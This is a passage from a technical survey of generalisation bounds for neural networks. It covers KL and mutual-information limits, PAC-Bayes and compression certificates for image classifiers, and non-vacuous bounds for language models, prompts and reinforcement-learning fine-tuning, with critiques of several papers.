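A more specific limitation of the KL divergence is that KL(Q‖P) stays the same when we apply the same invertible transformation to the parameters under both Q and P. Both densities change by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio Q/P. Mutual information and CMI are also unaffected by such a transformation of the learned parameters. These quantities depend on how the data change the distribution of the parameters, not on what the parameters do.

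Suppose an algorithm outputs a predictor made of two lists, leaving the first empty and copying the training examples into the second. If predictions use only the first list, the training data have no effect on them and the average generalisation gap is zero. If the predictor instead looks up answers in the second list and guesses when it finds none, it fits the training data perfectly but does badly on new data. Changing which list is used doesn't change the KL or the mutual information. Any valid bound on the gap that depends only on these quantities must be large enough for the learner that memorises, so it is loose for the other.

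Yueksel proves a similar separation for two accurate learners. Each uses the optimal number of examples for its own loss, and an invertible transformation turns one into the other, so their models carry the same information. But when noise with standard deviation n^(−2/3) is added to the loss differences, the first learner's differences carry at most 3n^(1/3) bits under every distribution in the family, while the second's carry at least n/8 bits under some distribution. With a million examples, the first bound is 300 bits and the second is 125,000.

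Transforming the posterior while leaving the prior fixed, as usually happens in practice, can change the KL. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged. If both weights start at 1 and the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation 1, the part of the KL that depends on the posterior's centre rises from 1 nat to 50, even though the two networks generalise equally well.

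## How tight are the bounds for trained image classifiers?

The failures in the previous section come from constructed problems, so they don't show how the bounds behave on real images. Before 2017 there was little evidence either way. John Langford and Rich Caruana computed a PAC-Bayes bound in 2001, but only for networks with two hidden units and a few hundred training examples. They moved each weight until the training error rose by about one percentage point, and used these distances to set the widths of a Gaussian posterior. This doesn't work for a large network, where hardly any weight affects the training error on its own.

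### Minimising the bound by gradient descent

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, let gradient descent choose the widths instead. They first trained a network in the ordinary way. They then centred a Gaussian Q on the trained weights, with a separate width for each weight, and adjusted its centre and widths to minimise

(average logistic loss under Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + a small grid term) / (2(n−1)) ).

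The logistic loss replaces the 0-1 loss, which has no useful gradient. The prior P is a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights, and the grid term in the bound accounts for choosing the prior's width after seeing the data. Each of the 200,000 steps draws one network from Q and updates Q using the gradient at that network. The final bound comes from estimating the training error of Q with 150,000 sampled networks and inverting the kl bound. For the smallest bound, the inversion gives 0.161, while the square-root form would give about 0.245.

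The task was easier than the usual MNIST problem because the networks only had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The six networks had 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters and were trained on 55,000 images. Their error bounds ranged from 0.161 to 0.223, about five to seven times the randomised networks' test errors of 0.032 to 0.035. The network with the smallest bound had 471,000 parameters and a KL of 5,144 nats, or about 0.011 nats per parameter. Its VC dimension is only known to be below 26 million, and that limit is far too high to give a useful bound from 55,000 images.

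When Dziugaite and Roy trained a similar network on random labels, the KL rose to 201,131 nats, or 3.7 per image, and the bound was vacuous. The method therefore distinguishes a network that has learned something from one that has memorised its data, although both have nearly the same number of parameters. This fits their hypothesis that ordinary training finds solutions surrounded by a large region of others that are nearly as good.

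The certificates cover only the randomised networks, not the original ones, which had about half the test error (0.013 to 0.018).

### Compressing ImageNet networks

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, returned to McAllester's penalty for description length. They deleted most of a network's weights, rounded the rest to a short list of values, and counted the bits needed to store the result. They then added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights. A network that tolerates noise doesn't need its weights specified so precisely, so fewer bits count towards the penalty.

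"Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale" (Zhou et al., 2019) reports a bound of 46% on the error rate of a compressed LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, on the ten-class MNIST problem. Compression kept 1.5% of the network's 431,000 parameters and reduced its size to 8.1 KiB. The allowance for noise in the weights lowered the effective size to 6.23 KiB, or about 35,000 nats, which is 0.59 nats for each of the 60,000 training images. At that size, the kl bound would be about 45% even with no training errors.

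ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. For MobileNet, a network designed for phones, Zhou and colleagues reached an effective size of 350 KiB and bounded the error rate at 96.5% with one guess per photograph and 89% with five. Both bounds are non-vacuous, since random guessing would have error rates of 99.9% with one guess and 99.5% with five, but the compressed network's actual error with one guess was about 40%. They also applied the plain description-length bound to SqueezeNet, which others had already compressed to 0.47 MiB, and got 98.6%. That bound needs no added noise, so it holds for a fixed network that someone could deploy. The MNIST and MobileNet bounds hold for compressed networks with noise in their weights.

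The networks would have to be much more compressible to give a sharp bound. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet network with 10% training error, 30% test error and an effective size of 30 KiB. Its bound would be about 32%.

To check whether networks that overfit are harder to compress, they also trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of the labels randomised. Every version could lose half its weights with almost no change in training accuracy. With heavier pruning, accuracy fell faster for the networks that had more random labels to memorise.

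### Learning the prior from half the images

In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues made two main changes to the 2017 method. They trained on tighter relaxations of the kl bound, including the one by Thiemann and colleagues, and tried priors learned from half the training images. They used all ten MNIST digits. The table gives their results for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units.

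| Prior | Training objective | Certificate | Test error of the randomised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | McAllester's form | 0.330 | 0.141 |
| Random initial weights | Refined Pinsker form | 0.316 | 0.092 |
| Learned from half the images | McAllester's form | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Learned from half the images | Refined Pinsker form | 0.028 | 0.020 |

The new objective lowered the certificate by about 0.015 and the learned prior lowered it by almost 0.29. The best certificate was 0.0279. (With 30,000 images left for the bound, Maurer's inequality gives about 0.0285 for the training error and KL they report, so the published figure may be slightly too low.)

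With the learned prior, training on the bound barely changed the predictor. The network at the centre of the prior and the final randomised network both had a test error of 0.0202, and the KL divergence was only about 0.001 nats per image. For a small convolutional network, the test error was 0.0104 before and after training on the bound, and the certificate was 0.0155.

When the prior was centred on the random initial weights, nearly all the learning happened after the prior was fixed, but it was hard to get both a small certificate and an accurate network. An objective that gave less weight to the KL term produced a randomised network with 2.9% test error but a certificate of 55%.

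On CIFAR-10, the smallest certificate was 16.7%, for a 15-layer network with about 13 million parameters whose prior was learned from 70% of the images. The network's test error was 14.8%, compared with 14.9% for the centre of the prior. Training on the bound helped more in one case, where a nine-layer network with a prior learned from half the data improved from 25.2% to 23.1% test error. However, its certificate was 37%, looser than the 29% from an objective that improved the network less.

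### Comparison with a held-out test

If a fixed network misclassifies 200 of 10,000 held-out images, the binomial upper bound on its risk is 2.25% at 95% confidence, and the simpler Chernoff bound is 2.36%. Both bounds take a second to compute, work for any network, and apply to the exact network to be deployed.

The images that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did not use to train the prior could have served as such a test. The next table shows the binomial bound for the network at the centre of the prior, at their confidence level of 96.5%, assuming that the network's error on those images equals its error on the official test set.

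| Network | Images not used for the prior | PAC-Bayes certificate | Plain test of the prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 15,000 | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The plain test gives the tighter bound each time, and it does so for a network that has almost the same accuracy and needs no randomisation. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, leave out learned priors for this reason. They write that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, learning the prior becomes equivalent to a train-test split with the PAC-Bayes machinery added.

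One advantage of PAC-Bayes over a test set is that all the data can go into training, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call "self-certified learning". This matters most when labelled examples are scarce, as in the small-sample experiments by Foong and colleagues. On MNIST, however, using all 60,000 images for both training and certification gives a certificate of 0.316 instead of 0.022.

The bound can also serve as a training objective and a way to choose settings. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained some posteriors for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, without overfitting, but their priors overfitted easily and needed dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, settings with smaller certificates also tended to have smaller test errors. One can therefore pick the run with the smallest certificate without a validation set. Choosing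 among C runs adds ln C to the KL, which is 6.4 nats for 600 runs.

A third possible advantage is that a bound may help explain why a classifier generalises, which a test score doesn't do. The 2017 experiment links generalisation to tolerance to noise, and the compression bounds link it to a short description, both of which can be measured. But a bound of 16% doesn't explain why the error rate is as low as 3%, and the learned-prior certificates lose most of this advantage, for the reason given in the section on priors.

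### Noisy training and measured information

Mutual information bounds suit stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the noisy training method from the section on priors. Its noise hides part of what each step reveals about the data. Suppose a step moves the weights by −η times the gradient of the training loss and adds noise with variance 2η/λ in each weight. If the gradient's length is at most G, the standard formula for a noisy Gaussian channel limits the new information in that step to

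ηλG²/4 nats.

By the chain rule, the information in the final weights is at most the sum of the information added at each step. With η = 0.001, λ = 1,000 and G = 1, each step adds at most 0.25 nats. For 55,000 training images, the bound on the average gap is then 0.15 after 10,000 steps, 0.48 after 100,000 and 1 after 440,000.

The bound grows because the calculation adds information at every step and never subtracts any, even though later noise erases much of what earlier steps revealed. If the process runs long enough, with weight decay to keep the weights from drifting away, its output approaches a Gibbs posterior. For a training loss between 0 and 1, the average gap of that posterior is at most λ/(2n), or 0.009 here. Later SGLD bounds replace the gradient's length with how much the gradient changes when the training examples change. This makes each term much smaller, but the bounds still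 add up the terms over the steps.

Measuring conditional mutual information avoids this sum because it requires only the finished network. In 2021, Harutyunyan and co-authors measured f-CMI, the version based on predictions, for networks trained on up to 4,000 MNIST images to distinguish 4s from 9s. They also measured it for a pre-trained 50-layer network fine-tuned on up to 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. They kept the image pairs fixed and repeated the training 30 or 40 times with new coin flips to estimate how much the two predictions for each pair reveal about its coin flip. Hellström and Durisi used the same approach in 2022 for evaluated CMI, which is based on losses.

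A hypothetical example shows roughly how tight such a bound can be. Suppose the network makes no training errors, and one pair in ten contains a hard image that the network gets wrong whenever it isn't in the training set. The average gap is then 0.05, because the hard image is left out half the time. In those pairs the predictions determine the coin flip, so they carry ln 2 nats of information about it, and in the other pairs they carry none. Averaging √(2 × information) over all the pairs gives a bound of 0.12.

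Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, note that CMI bounds tend to be non-vacuous for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, but that these bounds either hold only on average or limit the error on the unused half of the list, not the true risk.

### Certificates without a learned prior in 2025

García-Pérez and colleagues returned to priors centred on random initial weights and trained directly on the exact kl bound. For a training error p and a complexity term K, the equation kl(p‖q) = K defines the bound q and determines how it responds to small changes in p and K:

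dq = [ ( ln((1−p)/(1−q)) + ln(q/p) ) dp + dK ] / ( (1−p)/(1−q) − p/q ).

For p = 0.587 and q = 0.738, this gives dq = 0.88 dp + 1.28 dK. Gradient descent can therefore balance fit against complexity correctly at every step, without using a looser formula. They also corrected for training on the cross-entropy loss when the certificate is for the 0-1 loss. The two losses were roughly proportional in their runs, so they multiplied one by a running estimate of the ratio.

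Their best CIFAR-10 result, which gave the values of p and q above, is an error certificate of 73.8% for a network with 9,946 parameters, compared with 90% error for random guessing. A network with 316,000 parameters got a certificate of 75.8%, and networks with nine or more layers still give vacuous bounds. They describe their CIFAR-10 certificates as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, which is true only if one excludes bounds that use learned priors.

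On MNIST, García-Pérez and colleagues reached a certificate of 0.315 with the same fully connected architecture for which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported 0.3155 five years earlier. All of these certificates are for randomised networks. García-Pérez and colleagues blame the KL term, which grows with the number of parameters even when far fewer directions in parameter space matter. They think PAC-Bayes in its current state is very unlikely to explain why deep learning works.

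### Certificates for unmodified networks

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report certified upper bounds on the error of 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters, exactly as trained. For one large network with a validation error of 0.2, the bound is 0.3. To compute the bound, they divide the space of possible examples into K regions and add a term to the training error that depends on how many training examples fall into each region.

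The theorem cannot be correct as stated. Its bound depends on the network and its training only through the training error. For 1.2 million examples spread evenly over 200 regions, the added term is about 0.26 at 95% confidence. A counterexample is a classifier that memorises its training images with their labels and guesses on everything else. If the labels are coin flips, its training error is 0 and its true error is 0.5, but the theorem limits the true error to about 0.26. The proof seems to go wrong where it fixes the trained model and then treats the training examples as fresh draws, even though knowing the model reveals a lot about them. Bazinet and colleagues list the guarantee as vacuous but don't raise this objection.

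Their own method does certify the unmodified network, but it needs extra unlabelled images. It starts with a surrogate, which is a second, simpler model that has a good bound of its own and imitates the target network. Whenever the target is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. So

R(target) ≤ R(surrogate) + (probability that they disagree).

Counting how often the surrogate and the target disagree requires no labels. If both models were fixed before the unlabelled images were seen, an ordinary test-set bound applies to the disagreement rate. Adding this bound to the surrogate's certificate bounds the target's error. For example, if the surrogate has a certificate of 5% and disagrees with the target on 100 of 5,000 images, the target's error is at most about 7.4%. The probability that this combined bound fails is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the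 two bounds.

Bazinet and colleagues tested this method on a convolutional network for MNIST, an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, and two text classifiers. Their surrogates came from PAC-Bayes, model compression, and models that depend on only a few training examples. They report much tighter certificates than earlier methods that leave the target unchanged. The bound holds however the target was trained and doesn't include its size. However, the certificate can never be smaller than the surrogate's, so it is loose for a target that is far more accurate than any certifiable model. If the 5,000 images had labels and the target got 1% of them wrong, a plain test would certify an error rate of at most 1.3%. The method is therefore most useful where images are plentiful and labels are expensive.

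*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, October 2026) proposed removing the parameter count by putting the prior on data distributions instead of weights. A Dirichlet process is a random probability distribution. Drawing a distribution from the process and training a network on it gives the prior over networks. Updating the process on the real sample and then doing the same gives the posterior. Training is a calculation on the data, so it cannot increase the KL. The KL between the prior and posterior over networks is therefore at most the KL between the two Dirichlet processes, whatever the size of the network.

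Up to this point the argument is sound. But the KL between the two processes is infinite when the prior spreads its data continuously, because the updated process gives positive probability to the exact training examples and the prior almost never does. Vashishtha replaces it with a KL computed only from the probability in each of K cells. Merging examples into cells discards information, so this second KL is a lower bound on the first, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound needs an upper bound. With a single cell the second KL is zero, and the theorem would then imply that any such randomised network, even one that had memorised random labels, has a true error within 0.9 percentage points of its training error at 60,000 examples.

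The reported MNIST certificates for three convolutional networks are 8.8% to 9.4%, while their test errors are 0.8% to 1.0%. The largest network has 4.2 million parameters. The theorem concerns randomised networks, trained on random reweightings of the data mixed with some synthetic examples. In every row of the results, including a linear classifier with a certificate of 16.1%, the certificate is the training error plus 8.7 percentage points.

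## How tight are the bounds for language models?

A language model is also a classifier. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its usual score is the log-loss, which is the average over tokens of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual next token. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Guessing uniformly among them gives a log-loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

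The bounds for image classifiers don't carry over directly to language models. The log-loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. The tokens in a text also depend on one another, and a model with billions of parameters takes billions of bits to describe.

### The first non-vacuous bounds

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, limited the loss by prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's predictions with uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a mixing weight α, the smoothed probability of a token x is

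(1 − α)·p(x) + α/V.

Smoothing gives every token a probability of at least α/V, so the loss never exceeds log₂(V/α). For α = 0.1, that limit is 18.9 bits, and smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. If losses lie in an interval of width Δ, McAllester's description-length bound still holds with its margin multiplied by Δ.

To get independent examples, they treated each document as one example and averaged the loss over its tokens. Their training data, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens but only about eight million documents. With Δ = 18.8, a margin of 2 bits then limits the model's description to about 260,000 bits, or one bit for every 475 of the 124 million parameters in the smallest GPT-2.

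They reached such sizes by training the model in a restricted form from the start. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) writes the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 4, this takes 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. A fixed random matrix then generates all the LoRA entries from a much shorter list of trainable numbers. The starting weights and the random matrix come from a random seed, so only the short list needs to be encoded. They rounded its entries to 11 or 17 levels and used arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common levels. A list of 25,000 numbers with 11 levels takes at most 11 kilobytes.

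The resulting bound for the 124-million-parameter model was 12.12 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of 10.53 on validation data. The bound on the error rate was 96.41% with one guess per token and 58.34% with 100 guesses. Uniform guessing would give error rates of 99.99% and 99.80%, respectively.

The bound is fairly close to the measured loss, but the compressed model is poor and mostly writes ungrammatical text. Ordinary training of the same architecture gives a loss of 4.35 bits but a vacuous bound of 70.76.

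Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models have better bounds. Four models with 354 to 849 million parameters had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. These differences are small and don't follow the order of model size. The error bounds with a hundred guesses were slightly worse for all four. The results show that a larger model doesn't necessarily have a looser bound, but they are weak evidence that bounds improve with size.

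### Using every token

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, replaced independence with a martingale argument of the kind described in the section on changed assumptions. Let ℓ_i(w) be the loss of model w on token i, and let μ_i(w) be its expected loss if we drew that token again after the same preceding text. Given that text, the difference μ_i(w) − ℓ_i(w) has mean zero, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to such sequences, and a union bound over models then give, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all w at once,

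(1/m) Σ μ_i(w) ≤ (1/m) Σ ℓ_i(w) + Δ √( (ln(1/P(w)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

Here m is the number of tokens. With 9 billion tokens in place of eight million documents, the same margin allows a description about 1,100 times as long. Lotfi and colleagues also let the model choose a separate α for each token. (The interval widths then depend on the text, so the proof strictly needs a grid of λ values, but a few extra nats make no difference at this scale.)

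The left side is the expected loss on freshly drawn next tokens in contexts from the training data, not the expected loss on new documents. If a training page contains the sentence "My favourite colour is green", the bound concerns how well the model predicts the colour when someone else completes "My favourite colour is". A model that had memorised "green" would often be wrong, so a low loss requires some generalisation. But where the context allows only one next token, memorising that token is enough for a low loss.

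To show that this quantity is still meaningful, they estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, using a larger model to draw the fresh tokens. The estimates had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. This is weak support, because almost any measure that improves with model size would correlate strongly with accuracy across these four models. The bounds themselves, however, get worse as the models grow. For OpenAI's published GPT-2 models with rounded weights, the bound rises from 7.61 bits at 124 million parameters to 8.50 at 355 million and 10.47 at 774 million.

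The larger bit budget made the random projection unnecessary. Among models trained from scratch in a compressed form, the best bound was 7.65 bits, achieved with Monarch matrices (products of two block-diagonal matrices with a reordering in between). Rounding the weights of the published GPT-2 gave a slightly better bound of 7.61 bits, and the rounded model still writes fluent text.

Markov chains, which predict from a table of how often each token follows the last k tokens, give a baseline for these bounds. A table of token frequencies alone (k = 0) has a bound of 11.3 bits, so 12.12 is a weak guarantee. The best Markov chain bound is 10.5, at k = 1, and longer contexts make the tables too large. The bound of 7.61 is therefore much lower than simple token statistics can guarantee.

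The largest models tested were Meta's LLaMA models, with weights rounded to two bits, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. For LLaMA2, the bounds were 4.28 bits with 7 billion parameters, 4.52 with 13 billion and 6.14 with 70 billion, while uniform guessing gives 14.97. (The paper's main table lists 6.39 for the largest model, apparently the figure for the chat version.) With Δ = 18, two bits per weight produce a margin of about 1.1 bits for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest. The rest of each bound, about 3.1 and 2.5 bits, comes from the training loss and small corrections, so the largest model has the loosest bound even though it fits the data best.

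The same paper applies the method to antibody sequences. Biologists often start from a known sequence and change parts of it, so they need predictions in familiar contexts. For a model with 94 million parameters, the bound was 1.62 bits, compared with a measured loss of about 1.0 bits and 4.86 bits for uniform guessing.

### Bounds that improve with scale

Azuma's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of losses, even if the actual losses vary little. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a martingale inequality that uses the observed spread. Before each token arrives, let g be the loss the model would expect if its own probabilities were correct. Define v(x) = x − ln(1 + x), so that exp(x − v(x)) = 1 + x. For t > 0 small enough that t(ℓ − g) stays below 1,

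exp( t(μ − ℓ) − v(t(g − ℓ)) ) = exp(t(μ − g)) · (1 + t(g − ℓ)).

Conditional on the context, the right side has mean exp(t(μ − g))(1 − t(μ − g)), which is at most 1. Multiplying these factors over all tokens gives a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality completes the proof. For small x, v(x) is about x²/2, so the penalty depends on how far the losses are from the model's forecasts.

Let C be the model's description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. The gap between the expected loss of the rounded, smoothed model and the training loss of the original is then at most

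C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (the increase in training loss from rounding),

where Σ measures the spread of the losses and √(2C) pays for smoothing. "Compute-optimal" training uses about 20 tokens per parameter at every scale, so three bits per parameter give C = 0.104. With V = 50,000, Σ = 0.3 and a rounding loss of 0.1 nats, the terms are 1.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 1.8 nats per token. Azuma's inequality would give about 3.1.

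Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of openly documented models, with parameters rounded to four bits each. They left out the 12-billion-parameter version because the rounding damaged it. The bound fell as the models grew. By their fitted formula, Σ drops from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion, which lowers the bound by 0.16 nats. The two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), add about 2 nats at every size. The bound therefore improves mostly because larger models have a lower training loss.

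They also argue that C shrinks with scale. A sender could transmit the training text by encoding each token with the model as trained so far, and the receiver could repeat the training and end up with the same model. The length of this transmission minus the length of the text encoded with the finished model gives an estimate of the information in the model. For Pythia, this estimate grows roughly like the square root of the number of parameters, and it would fall below four bits per parameter at 20 to 30 billion parameters. A shorter encoding of the text might exist, in which case the subtraction removes too much, so a bound based on this estimate is not strictly guaranteed.

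*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active dictionary features instead of weights. Its bounds are non-vacuous but about 7 bits above the measured losses.

| Model | Bound, bits per token | Measured loss | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million, trained in compressed form | 12.12 | 10.53 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million, rounded | 7.61 | about 4.4 (similar unrounded model) | 15.62 |
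| LLaMA2, 7 billion, 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | about 3.1 (estimated above) | 14.97 |
| Finzi and colleagues' typical case | 5.5 | 2.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemma, 2 billion, feature count | 13.60 | 6.43 | 17.97 |

The first row concerns new documents, while the LLaMA2, rounded GPT-2 and Finzi rows concern new tokens in old contexts.

### Prompts

A user who adapts a language model by rewriting its prompt is choosing from a countable set of predictors, one for each possible text. In 2023, Akinwande and co-authors proposed using a language model's probability for each text as the prior, so that a natural-sounding prompt adds only a small penalty to the bound. With plenty of data, their bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

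Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, computed error bounds for prompts that had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech, using at most 160 examples. They conditioned the prior on a short description of the task, which made relevant prompts more probable. A search that minimised the bound chose "Is this hate speech?", with a penalty of 17.4 nats. This prompt had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2%, and a bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. With an empty description, the best bound was 88%.

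Inverting Maurer's inequality exactly for the same prompt would give a bound of 37%. However, the search tested promising prompts on more examples, so the sample size was not fixed in advance. Allowing for every size up to 160 adds 5.1 nats and raises the bound to 40%. A plain test on 160 fresh examples, with the same error rate, would give a bound of about 20%.

The penalty may still be useful for choosing prompts. A search for accuracy alone produced a long prompt defining hate speech, with a penalty of 83 nats. Its training error of 8.7% was lower than the short prompt's, but its test error of 14.1% was higher.

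### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the prior can be centred on the existing model, so only the change needs describing. Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and obtained error bounds of 35% for recognising duplicate questions and 39% for recognising grammatical sentences. Both bounds were above 50% when training started from random weights. But about 70% of the sentences in the grammar dataset are grammatical, so always answering "grammatical" would have an error rate of only about 30%.

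*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives much tighter bounds for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes an answer and a program checks whether it is correct. The model samples its answers at random, so the reward depends on the sampling as well as the problem. To handle this, Zhu, Alur and Kang drew random noise for every possible token in advance and always chose the token with the highest sum of score and noise. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the model, so the usual union bound applies.

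They trained a "teacher" with an ordinary LoRA update, then trained a "student" to imitate it while adjusting only 16 numbers in each of 249 parts of the network. They rounded these 3,984 numbers to five levels. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. The table gives the length of the student's description and the margin that their formula subtracts from the student's measured accuracy, at 95% confidence.

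| Task | Problems in the dataset | Description, bits | Margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies exceed the original model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51 percentage points, so the training improved accuracy on these tasks. Some of the gain may come from learning the required answer format.

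A held-out test would have been tighter and easier. Each training run used 200 batches of 64 problems, or at most 12,800 problems, so most of each dataset went unused. Testing on 4,096 unused problems gives a margin of 1.9 points and could certify the more accurate teacher directly.

Many of these problems come from public benchmarks. If Qwen's developers trained on some of them, the prior is not independent of the sample, so the guarantee no longer holds as stated. A held-out test on those problems would have the same weakness.

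### What the certificates cover

Most of these guarantees are for a rounded and smoothed copy of the model. Than and Phan object that a tight bound for the copy need not be informative about the original, because the theorem does not limit the difference between them. Compression can also change some abilities more than others. As Lotfi and colleagues rounded models more coarsely, the models forgot random number sequences much sooner than sequences with a simple pattern.

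A low log-loss on web text doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are true or useful. For example, the chat versions of LLaMA2 have looser bounds than the base versions (4.54 bits instead of 4.28 for the smallest model) because the bounds measure prediction of web text, not of the conversations the chat versions were built for.

None of the bounds computed from training data applies when the distribution changes. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four students on the other three tasks, using new problems with known answers. The students had not trained on those problems, so the bound needed no description-length penalty and was an ordinary test-set bound. In nine of the twelve cases the bound exceeded the original model's accuracy, but the student trained on database queries was 4 points below the original model on mathematics.
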